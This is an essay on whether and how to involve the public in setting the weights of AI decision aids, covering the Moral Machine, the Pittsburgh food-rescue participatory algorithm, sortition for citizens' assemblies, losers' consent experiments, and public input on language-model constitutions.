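In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes the call to involve more people more directly in more decisions about AI. He argues that wider participation does not meet a real demand for legitimacy, overlaps with existing institutions, and uses resources in ways that create injustices. He also thinks it produces its own moral oversights and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that motivate the call. He would rather make the administrative bodies that carry out collective decisions more democratic.

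The US organ network already has committees and must follow federal law, so an outside poll would add little authority to the weights used in organ allocation. A more demanding process can also give less influence to the people with the most at stake, because someone who spends three days a week on dialysis has less time for a series of workshops than a healthy volunteer.

Existing institutions can also fail to supervise the weights. If a company keeps its car's priorities secret, a pedestrian can do little to influence them by voting for a parliament until someone forces the company to disclose them. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (2025), Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues answer eight sceptical arguments that they consider misconceptions. They accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks but warn against dismissing it prematurely. Himmelreich's case is strongest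 where an accountable body already sets and publishes the weights. It gives less reason to trust a private builder without such oversight.

### Whether answering a dilemma is having a say

People who vote in a referendum normally know that the result may become policy. They can hear arguments beforehand and campaign for a different result later. Visitors to the Moral Machine had little of this knowledge or opportunity. The site began as a psychological study, so most visitors probably did not know they were helping to write a rule. Harris complains that they answered instantly and thoughtlessly, as if playing a computer game.

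They also answered a different question from the one a regulator faces. *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019) objects that the experiment asks what an individual should do while driving and then turns the answer into a rule for all autonomous vehicles. Furey and Hill (2020) give an example in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*. A car that cannot stop must hit one of two other vehicles, one with a passenger wearing a seat belt and one with a passenger who is not. Hitting the vehicle whose passenger is wearing a belt will probably save a life, since that passenger is more likely to survive. But if every car followed this rule, wearing a seat belt would make a person a target. Someone judging a single crash has no reason to consider what behavior the rule would encourage.

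People can also approve of a rule without agreeing to live under it. In an earlier survey by members of the Moral Machine team, which Savulescu and colleagues describe, 76% of participants preferred cars that would save the most lives, but this was partly a preference about what other people should drive. On a scale from 1 to 100, participants rated their willingness to buy a car at about 50 if it protected them and their families and 19 if it would sacrifice them. They were also less likely to buy a self-driving car if the government required it to save the most lives.

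A survey can come closer to giving people a real say. The Pittsburgh participants, for example, knew what their answers were for and could reject the fitted model. A lecturer could tell her students what the weights are for, let them hear objections, and repeat the vote each year. Without a repeat vote, the weights stay in force even after voters change their minds.

These improvements make the answers a better expression of the voters' will. They give no say to people who did not take part.

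### Votes as evidence for someone else's decision

The Moral Machine's creators write in *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, published in Behavioral Scientist, that nobody should translate the votes directly into policy or hand them to engineers to code into cars. They want officials to treat the votes as one source of information about the public, alongside opinion polls and public comments. Officials who reject a popular preference would then at least know that they have to explain why.

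The votes might also help when experts disagree. The German commission recommended programming cars to reduce the number of injuries, but also prohibited offsetting victims against one another. The Moral Machine team thinks these recommendations contradict each other, and suggests that officials could use citizens' preferences to choose between them. This would give the public some influence without letting a majority override a right. However, someone still has to decide when experts are evenly divided, and a broad definition would let the votes decide a great deal.

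Furey and Hill doubt that the project was only meant to inform discussion. They note that members of its team also helped build the 2018 voting-based system, whose developers wrote that it can arguably "make credible decisions on ethical dilemmas". That system would act on the votes with no official in between. Its developers called it a proof of concept, so building it is compatible with wanting only to inform discussion, as long as nobody uses it in a car. But the same votes can be used as advice or to make decisions, so a promise to use them only as advice has to cover what later engineers do with them.

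Savulescu and colleagues propose a procedure, collective reflective equilibrium in practice, that gives the public more influence than Harris would but less than a referendum would. It adapts a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls, in which a person adjusts her judgements about cases and her general principles until they fit together. In their version, policymakers and other deliberators look for a fit between the public's judgements and several competing moral theories.

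The procedure begins with surveys, focus groups or citizens' juries. Researchers then discard answers that depend on wording, mood or an unrepresentative sample. They give more weight to what people do than to what they say they would do. The deliberators compare the remaining preferences with the main moral theories and with existing principles and guidelines. A preference has a stronger claim to shape policy if more of these support it. If a preference conflicts with most reasonable theories, the deliberators dismiss it even if it is popular. When the theories conflict with each other, public opinion counts for more.

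Savulescu and colleagues see a strong case for letting one preference in the Moral Machine's results, saving more people, shape policy, because the public, utilitarianism and contractualism all support it. They think the preference for saving the young needs more deliberation, and that perhaps only large differences in age should count. In a separate survey about infants in intensive care, participants tended to prefer a coin toss when one infant would live to 40 and the other to 41.

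This is a better use of votes than averaging them into weights, because it gives reasons for accepting some preferences and rejecting others. But the quality of the screening depends on the people who do it. Savulescu and colleagues recognise that the Moral Machine's visitors selected themselves, but are reassured by the size of the data set and the small differences between demographic groups, neither of which rules out selection bias.

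The choice of theories also affects the result. Savulescu and colleagues distinguish political legitimacy, which supports using principles the population already shares, from moral justification, which supports using theories philosophers still take seriously after long criticism. They prioritise moral justification but try not to neglect legitimacy. A well-justified policy can therefore lack authority over people who had no part in adopting it, and many laws have authority even though they are mistaken.

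### One course's votes, used on outsiders and on itself

Political scientists often divide legitimacy into three kinds. Input legitimacy depends on who took part, throughput legitimacy on how the process ran, and output legitimacy on what it produced. A builder can do well on one and badly on another. For example, the Moral Machine had millions of participants but almost no discussion, while the German commission had months of discussion among specialists but only fourteen members.

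Suppose the lecturer's students vote on weights for ranking patients at the town's hospital. Later they use the same method to set weights for sharing 20 places in a popular laboratory among the 46 people on the course.

| | Ranking the town's patients | Sharing laboratory places |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Students, few of whom are patients at the hospital | Nearly everyone who wants a place |
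| How the process ran | Students can hear reasons and vote again, but patients cannot | Students can hear reasons, object and vote again |
| What it produced | Possibly good decisions, which the hospital must check | Possibly fair shares, within the university's rules |

Patients had no say in the weights used on them, and a better-run seminar would not fix that. A month of careful discussion might make the students' judgements wiser, but a patient could still ask why she should accept decisions made by people she did not choose and cannot remove. Good results are a better defence. If the weights lead to fewer deaths and respect patients' rights, the hospital has a reason to use them. It would have the same reason if a single doctor had written them, so the students' votes add no authority.

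The hospital's board could treat the students' weights as a proposal and adopt them. The weights would then bind patients as much as the board's other decisions do, because the board has legal responsibility and patients can complain to it or go to court. This is probably the only way one course's votes could properly govern outsiders, and it depends on the board actually examining the weights before approving them.

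The vote on laboratory places has a much better claim to authority, because the voters live with the result and a student who loses this term can argue for different weights next term. Even so, the students cannot vote for anything they like. If 40 of the 46 gave a negative weight to needing a wheelchair-accessible bench, the other six would be right to reject the result, and the university should overrule it. The lecturer's power over grades and the absence of next year's students from the vote are also still problems here.

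### When losers accept the result

People who lose a vote sometimes accept the result, which political scientists call losers' consent. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested whether hearing from other participants makes this more likely. They recruited 181 people in the United States through Prolific, an online service for paid research participants, to vote on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and a strong priority for domestic applicants. Each participant then saw simulated decisions that went against their votes.

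The experiment had four groups. In one, participants first gave a 45-minute spoken interview to an AI system about their lives and views. In another, participants saw a display that placed the interviewees along a line from low to high support for the proposal, and they could hear recordings of people explaining their experiences. A third group did both, and the fourth did neither.

The display increased trust in the outcomes by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decisions by 0.77. Willingness to abide by the decisions rose by 0.34, though the evidence was weaker (p = 0.06). Participants said they had learned about the topics, but their support for the policies hardly changed. They seem to accept the process more without being persuaded that the result was right, which is what losers' consent requires.

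The 0.71 increase applies to people who had not given an interview. For those who had, the researchers' model implies an increase of only about 0.18, because the interview reduced the display's effect by 0.53. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. The groups may also have differed from the start, since the interviewees had agreed to come back a week later and the researchers recruited the others separately. Still, the result gives builders reason to doubt that asking people for more of their time will always make them more willing to accept losing. The interview did make people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations.

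In follow-up conversations, participants asked to see who had voted and how, to learn why a proposal had failed, and to vote again. One objected that majority support is not a reason, because it doesn't show whether the policy would be good for business. Most decision aids offer none of this to the people they rank. A patient who learns only that her score was too low has even less information than the participants who saw no display.

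A survey about language models found high acceptance as well. For *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had a chatbot interview a representative sample of 500 Americans about what a model should pay attention to when it answers requests for advice. They used three deliberately divisive requests, including one about abortion. The chatbot turned the replies into short descriptions of values, such as helping a person make her own choice without imposing an agenda. Participants then judged which of two values was wiser in a given situation. The researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph", a map of which values people consider wiser than others in each situation.

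89.1% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value had not come out as the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had identified these people as experts beforehand. These results are encouraging, given how strongly Americans disagree about abortion. But participants judged only the graph. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model for later work, so no participant had yet received advice they disliked because their value had ranked lower.

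### Why feeling fairly treated is not enough

In the experiment on losers' consent, the researchers fixed the outcomes in advance and chose which interviewees to display so that average support matched the announced result. Supporters and opponents of the higher minimum wage each saw a crowd that mostly disagreed with them. This was a sensible way to study people who lose, but the display increased trust in decisions that no real vote had produced. One participant who had not seen the display correctly suspected that the process was rigged.

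People can also feel unfairly treated by a fair process. Another participant in the same study admitted that she would believe the organisers had listened if a proposal went her way, but would not feel heard if it failed. Approval can't be the test of legitimacy, because a sore loser may reject a fair election and a skilful designer may win approval for a fake one. It is still useful evidence, and if most losers reject a process, the builder should find out whether they have noticed a real fault. But she also has to check facts that participants may be unable to see, such as whether their answers affected the weights.

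Both studies surveyed people who had taken part. If 89% of the lecturer's students called their vote fair, the hospital would learn nothing from that about its patients. Overall approval can also be high even when a group with good reason to object rejects the process. Suppose a builder surveys 100 people, including 10 patients whom the weights move down the list. If all 10 reject the process and everyone else accepts it, approval is still 90%.

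### When the votes only advise

The students' weights need less authority if the hospital's board treats them as one opinion among several than if they determine the decision. Patients then don't have to accept the students as their representatives, but they do need a board that has the right to decide and is accountable for what it does. The main requirement on the students' side is honesty, so the lecturer has to tell the board who voted, what the questions were, and which answers the survey left out. Even a convenience sample can then be useful, for example by raising a consideration the board had overlooked.

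The board must also be free to disagree with the advice, which depends on when it receives it. Cars and kidney exchanges would apply the weights automatically, so officials can treat votes as advice only while they are writing the rules. Once the weights are in use, they apply to a patient in every case, and it makes little difference to her that the votes were only advisory.

When an aid recommends a choice in each case, its builder can measure how often it changes the decision. Suppose a hospital committee follows the aid in 98% of cases. The members may independently agree with it, or they may be deferring to it. To find out, the hospital could have them decide a random set of 100 cases before seeing the recommendations. If their choices match the aid's in only 80, the aid is probably changing about 18 decisions in every 100. For the patients in those cases, the recommendation is close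 to a final decision, so the hospital should justify the weights as if they were binding.

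## Ways to recruit and involve the people who should count

The lecturer could try to give her students' weights more authority at the town's hospital by recruiting townspeople, giving the voters more influence over the finished model, or letting them choose the questions. Recruitment helps when people are missing from the vote, more influence helps when voters have little say in the finished model, and choosing the questions helps when somebody else controls the agenda. Fixing one problem can leave the others in place. A perfectly representative sample of the town may still be given a survey that omits the answer most people want, and students who control every step still don't represent the town.

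### Finding the people who are missing

In a probability sample, every member of the target population has a known, nonzero chance of selection. The builder needs a list, such as the hospital's patient register or the town's postal addresses, and draws names from it at random. Because the draw ignores people's opinions, 50 residents chosen by lottery can tell the lecturer more about the town than 1,000 of her students. But lists leave some people out, and some of the people selected refuse to take part. If she writes to 500 addresses and 50 people reply, those 50 have partly selected themselves, and their views may differ from those of the other 450.

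Quotas are cheaper. The builder decides in advance how many people she wants of each age, sex and region, then recruits until she has them. This controls each group's share of the sample, but not which members of the group take part. Twenty people over 70 from an online survey panel are the right age, but they are probably healthier and more comfortable with computers than people over 70 on dialysis.

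A builder with an unrepresentative sample can reweight it by post-stratification, as Awad and colleagues did with the Moral Machine's US visitors. For example, if older people are underrepresented among 200 residents who say how much a patient's youth should count, the builder can give older residents' answers more weight.

| | Under 55 | 55 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the town | 60% | 40% |
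| People in the sample | 160 | 40 |
| Share of the sample | 80% | 20% |
| Average weight on youth | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| How much each answer counts after reweighting | 0.75 | 2 |

The unadjusted average is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70. To correct it, the builder weights each answer by the group's share of the town divided by the group's share of the sample, so each older person's answer counts double. The new average is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60, but it is less precise. If opinions vary equally within both groups, the 200 weighted answers have as much random error as about 160 unweighted ones.

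With only four older people in the sample, each of their answers would count 20 times, and each person would determine a tenth of the town's result. With none, the builder couldn't calculate a weight, because that would mean dividing by zero. So no reweighting could make the Dutch campus sample, which had nobody over 54, represent older people. The researchers could merge age groups, but then about two participants aged 35 to 54 would stand in for everyone older.

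The builder can reduce other differences between people who answered and people who did not by adding more traits, such as education or health. This works only if she knows how common each combination of traits is in the town and has at least one person with each combination in her sample.

### Choosing a panel by lottery

Sortition means choosing participants by lottery, usually with quotas for age, sex, region and similar traits. Its best-known use is the citizens' assembly, a panel that contributes to a policy question. Organisers usually send out invitations and draw the panel from those willing to serve. Because members can hear evidence and argue with each other, an assembly can involve people more deeply than a survey, as well as include a better mix of them.

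The panel should resemble the population, and ideally everyone should have the same chance of serving on it. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues explain in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (2021) that these aims conflict when some groups volunteer more often than others. Suppose half of a town's adults have a degree, but 300 of the 400 volunteers do. A panel of 20 that matches the town needs ten graduates and ten non-graduates. Each graduate who volunteered then has a 3.3% chance of a place, and each non-graduate who volunteered has a 10% chance. If every volunteer had a 5% chance instead, the panel would have 15 graduates on average.

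Organisers normally balance several traits at once, and their method of finding a suitable panel can make volunteers' chances of selection more unequal than the quotas require. For example, a panel of two might need one man and one woman, with exactly one graduate between them. The 20 volunteers are nine male graduates, nine female non-graduates, one female graduate and one male non-graduate. Two kinds of pair meet the quotas: a male graduate with a female non-graduate, or the female graduate with the male non-graduate. If the organisers choose between the two kinds by tossing a coin, the female graduate and the male non-graduate each have a 50% chance of serving, while the other 18 volunteers each have less than 6%. If they choose the first kind nine times in ten, everyone has a 10% chance.

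Flanigan and colleagues developed algorithms that find such a lottery for real panels, making people's chances of selection as equal as the quotas allow. By the time their paper appeared, organisers had used one of the algorithms to select more than 40 assemblies. In data from ten assemblies, it gave substantially fairer chances than the previous best method. According to *Can AI make democracy fairer?* (2021), the researchers offer the software free on a website called Panelot. Onlookers cannot easily check a lottery run inside a computer, so Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia (2021) worked on a version in which organisers publicly draw one panel from a set of possible panels, each with an equal chance.

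*Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021), a post about the algorithm on the blog Equality by Lot, points out that the volunteers are usually very unrepresentative to begin with. This seriously limits what the algorithm can do, because it only distributes chances of selection among people who have volunteered. Someone who cannot leave a sick relative for a weekend has no chance under any version of it. Pay, childcare and transport would probably help that person more than a better algorithm would.

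A panel is also too small to set precise weights. If individual weights have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average weight across 40 people has a standard error of about 0.08, even if those people are a perfect random sample. A hospital could instead ask an assembly to choose the attributes and the answer options, then put the resulting questions to a larger random sample.

### How the Pittsburgh food charity's community built its algorithm

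Participatory design tries to give people more than a vote. It began in Scandinavia in the 1960s as a way to involve workers in planning their own jobs and workplaces. Lee and colleagues applied it to the food rescue service in Pittsburgh over a year. They worked with all three of the charity's staff responsible for matching donations, and with eight recipient organisations, six donors and six volunteers, counting a couple who took part together as one. Participants earned $10 an hour, and 15 of the 23 completed all the individual sessions.

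The participants weighed eight attributes: travel time, the size of the recipient organisation, local access to fresh food, income, poverty, the time since the last donation, the number of recent donations, and the type of food. The researchers left out addresses and types of organisation, which might have led people to guess at the clients' race, age or gender.

Participants who stayed with the project chose between a model fitted to their comparisons and a rule they had written by hand. They wrote the rule by giving points to each attribute, then tried it on a few cases and adjusted it. Thirteen of them then answered more comparisons to retrain the fitted model. Before they chose, a researcher showed them both models as graphs, labelled only X and Y, and went through the test cases on which the models' answers differed from each other or from the participant's.

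This procedure let people change their minds. One volunteer noticed that he had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided that size should not matter. A member of staff found that comparisons made her think about daily problems such as travel time, whereas her written rule favoured poor areas. She liked that the rule pushed her beyond her usual thinking, but chose the model fitted to her comparisons because it was closer to what she thought mattered in practice. In an ordinary survey, the researchers would have made that choice for her when they decided whether to ask for comparisons or a written rule.

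Participants also decided how much each group should count. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance*, a 2024 paper, points out that before any vote, someone has to decide whether all stakeholders count equally or some count for more. All but one of the Pittsburgh participants thought a group's influence should depend on its role. Nearly all gave the most influence to the staff, who know the whole operation, and the least to donors, whose involvement ends when the food leaves the building. The researchers averaged these proposals and divided each group's votes equally among its members.

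| Group | Share of votes | Number of models | Votes per model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 46% | 3 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 24% | 8 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 19% | 6 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 11% | 6 | 1.8 |

The software multiplies each model's Borda points by its votes, so one employee's model has more than eight times the influence of one donor's.

It was better for participants to set these shares than for the researchers to do so. But the participants gave nearly half the votes to three employees, even though the charity wanted an algorithm partly because its dispatchers' habits had skewed the distribution of food. A dispatcher also makes the final choice. The people who eat the food had no votes to offset the staff's influence and no part in setting the shares.

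In the simulation on past donations, the half of the organisations that received the least got about 20% of the donations under the algorithm, up from about 5% under the dispatchers. The algorithm also sent food to poorer areas, with a median poverty rate of 21.6%, compared with 18.3% before. Choosing recipients at random would have spread donations even more evenly, with a Gini index of 32 against the algorithm's 42, but it would not have favoured areas in need.

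These figures probably overstate the algorithm's performance somewhat. The simulation excluded organisations that were closed or did not handle the type of food, but a real pantry can also refuse a delivery or fail to answer the phone. Lee and colleagues also compared the algorithm only with the dispatchers and random choice. A rule written by the staff alone might have done as well, so the results do not show how much of the improvement came from including everyone else.

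Participation changed how people saw the charity. All the participants said the charity's openness and concern for fairness had increased their trust in the algorithm and the organisation. Eight became more sympathetic to the charity, some because they learned how hard the decisions were. The staff learned that they disagreed about which organisations to favour, and that volunteers cared less about driving time than the staff had assumed.

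Seeing other people's models could also reduce trust. One volunteer cared most about poverty, income and access to food, and she trusted the charity less after learning that its staff gave these factors little weight. She still considered the algorithm fair, though she could not tell whether other participants had put as much thought into their models as she had. The evidence on trust comes from interviews by researchers who had worked with the participants for a year. The study had no comparison group, and the eight people who left early did not give a final interview.

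The charity later adopted a ranking tool. Food Rescue Hero, the platform that it and similar charities use to route donations, describes the tool in *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution* and credits research done with Lee. The software removes organisations that are closed or cannot take the food, then ranks higher those that are nearby or have not received a donation recently. The lead dispatcher in Pittsburgh says it helps staff spread donations to newer and underserved organisations. Food Rescue Hero mentions no stakeholder votes or models of stakeholders' views. The tool also leaves out local food insecurity, because the figures are not available everywhere the platform operates. Need, which all the groups in the study had agreed on, therefore affects the ranking only indirectly.

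### Who controls the questions

From 2011, San Francisco's school district asked every family to rank as many of the city's 72 elementary schools as they wanted, and an algorithm satisfied the rankings as far as the number of places allowed. Few people liked the system, and in 2018 the district's board voted to replace it. Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, interviewed parents and studied the district's documents to find out what had gone wrong.

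The system treated each family's preferences as fixed, but parents formed them by touring schools, searching disorganised websites and asking friends. White, well-off parents said their peers strongly preferred a small set of schools, often those with more white and well-off pupils. The system also treated a ranking as a full statement of what a family needed. A parent without a car could not realistically choose a school across the city if no bus went there. An advisory council of African American parents wanted good programmes in the neighbourhoods where underserved children already lived, and no ranking of existing schools could express that. Finally, the system was built on the assumption that satisfying preferences was good for the city as a whole, but the schools would have remained heavily segregated by race and income even if every child had got their first choice.

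Only part of this criticism applies to decision aids built from moral judgements. San Francisco's parents were choosing for their own children, whereas the Pittsburgh participants mostly judged which strangers should get food. Robertson and Salehi accept that combining preferences can build trust when people have roughly equal power and resources, and cite the Pittsburgh project. But their complaint that people can choose only among the options they are given applies in full. Participants in Pittsburgh could choose between two pantries but could not vote to collect more food, and voters in a kidney study cannot vote to recruit more donors.

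Robertson and Salehi suggest letting families weigh features of schools, such as distance or language programmes, and comment on the system's settings, such as which children get priority. They also want families to discuss these choices with each other, using tools that so far only officials have had. In 2014 a doctoral student, Matt Kasman, showed the district's decision-makers a simulation in which giving local children higher priority made access to education less equal, so they rejected the proposal.

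Most projects that call themselves participatory do not go this far. For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Madaio and colleagues reviewed 80 papers on AI systems designed with participants and interviewed 12 of the researchers behind them.

| What happened in the projects | Number of projects |
|---|---|
| Participants helped shape the user interface | 80 of 80 |
| Project leaders chose who took part | 74 of 80 |
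| The same people took part more than once | 18 of 80 |
| Participants helped shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 of 80 |
| Participants had input into the model, such as its attributes or objective | 8 of 80 |
| Participants could rule out using AI | 0 of 80 |

The zero partly reflects how the researchers chose the papers. If a community had rejected an AI system at the first meeting, nobody would have designed one and written it up. The choice of papers is less likely to explain the other figures. Pittsburgh was unusual by these standards because participants shaped the model itself and met the researchers several times, but the researchers and the charity had already decided that there would be an algorithm.

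The interviews suggest that lack of time and money explains much of this. Researchers described pressure to publish, funding that might run out, and managers with their own targets. One researcher admitted that "participatory" could mean two hours, and argued that this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues disagree, because a token exercise can take people's time for somebody else's purposes and displace a more serious one.

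*The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultation without tangible results may tire people out. *Komitee Equal Shares*, a 2025 system for dividing a public budget, gives participants tangible results. A committee of citizens sets some of the voting rule's parameters before it runs, and each participant later gets a receipt showing how the rule spent their share of the money. A decision aid could similarly tell each voter how often its recommendations matched her model.

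The timing of involvement also matters. In *Designing for Proactive Accountability*, Katzman, Green and Dillahunt (2026) observe that marginalised communities often have little power over a new technology until after it has harmed them. They drew on Detroit's food sovereignty movement and held workshops in which participants anticipated how technology might affect the movement's work. A food charity could do something equivalent by asking pantry clients whether they want an algorithm at all before asking anyone to compare pantries.

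### Public input on language models

AI companies have run larger exercises that gave participants less control. In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to ask about 1,000 Americans how a chatbot should behave. The organisers chose participants to resemble US adults in age, gender, income and region. People voted on short statements and could add their own, which gave them some control over the agenda. The organisers then removed unsuitable statements, merged similar ones and turned the most widely supported into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model.

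Anthropic trained an experimental model on this list. Roughly half of the list's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The company kept its constitution but later added a principle on disability rights that came from the exercise.

In 2025, OpenAI consulted about 1,000 people from multiple countries on its Model Spec, the document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. Participants ranked possible replies to contested requests and explained their rankings. OpenAI compared their responses with the document, then adopted some of the changes their views implied and declined others.

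Both companies decided what to do with the answers. Lee and colleagues call this mediated participation and think it suits an organisation that wants to understand people's views while keeping full control of the design. It can correct a company's mistaken beliefs about what the public wants, but it gives the public no power to make the company act on those views. A sample of Americans, however well chosen, also leaves out everyone who uses the same chatbot in other countries.

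*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* proposes systems built from components that people contribute. In such systems, software could also give people more say in decisions, and a larger share of the proceeds, the more they contribute. This might attract more contributors, but it would favour those with the skills and computers to build a useful model, who may not be the people the system affects.

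### Language models as stand-ins for voters

A builder who cannot reach some group might be tempted to have a language model answer for it. In Pittsburgh, by contrast, each model learned from one person's own answers, and that person could reject it. Even those models go out of date. One researcher told Delgado and colleagues that participants' priorities had changed so much during a project that modelling them was like "trying to hit a moving target".

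A language model that has learned nothing from the voters is a poorer substitute. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave several models the same choices between kidney patients that people had faced in earlier studies. In one set of 14 dilemmas, people picked the less popular patient 17.3% of the time. The models did so between 0.2% and 6.2% of the time, even though each was given the full set 60 times. If a builder replaced 100 voters with 100 runs of one of these models, a minority of 17 would shrink to six at most, leaving hardly anyone for minority-protecting voting rules to protect.

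The models usually chose the same patient as people did when one patient was better on every attribute, but they often chose differently in controversial cases, where an aid's weights decide the outcome. When comparing the eight patient types from Freedman and colleagues' study, many models put light drinking ahead of youth, whereas people had done the reverse. In other cases, models gave more weight to the years of life a transplant would add, and people gave more to time on the waiting list. The models hardly ever chose to toss a coin when the researchers offered that option, though people did so regularly.

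The researchers took 40 decisions from each of 132 people, trained four smaller models on the first 30, and tested them on the last ten. Training on real votes raised the best model's accuracy from 58% to 77%. But a simple decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, reached 78% on the same data without any language model. The trained models were also poor at predicting when a person would be undecided, and missed more than three quarters of those cases.

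The test used later answers from the same 132 people, so it doesn't measure how well a model would predict someone who never voted. The original models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may imitate people better. But to check whether a model can represent people over 70, the builder would have to compare its answers with those of a good sample of that group, and she could then use the sample's answers instead. Simulated voters are more useful for trying out a questionnaire, where a mistake does little harm.

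### What a developer should publish about its voters

A hospital or regulator can judge these remedies only if the developer describes what it did. The developer should name the target population and the list it recruited from, say who had no chance to take part, and give the number of people at each stage of recruitment. A panel of 40 that matches the town is less impressive if the organisers invited 4,000 people and 240 volunteered.

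Lee and colleagues report much of this for Pittsburgh. They accepted replies to the charity's email in the order they arrived, while keeping a mix of backgrounds, and limited each group to five to eight people, apart from the three staff. All but one of the participants were white, and 14 of the 16 who answered a demographic survey had at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers also explain why the clients are missing and who set each group's share of the votes. Readers can therefore see that the software represents people who run, supply and deliver a food service, and can discount any claim that it represents the people who eat the food.

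The developer should also publish the exact questions with every answer option, the dates, any payment, and who chose the attributes. If it reweighted the sample, it should give the weights before and after, and the number of real people in the smallest group. If it used simulated voters, it should report them separately and never count them as participants.

Some of this information can identify people. In a group of three employees, two could work out the third's model from the published average. Lee and colleagues withheld personal details about the staff to keep them anonymous. In such cases, an independent auditor could examine the individual models while the public sees a summary.

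Finally, the developer should test how much each group affects the decisions. It can rerun past cases without one group's votes and count how often the top recommendation changes. In Pittsburgh, removing the three staff models would show how much of the ranking depends on the people who were already choosing where the food went.
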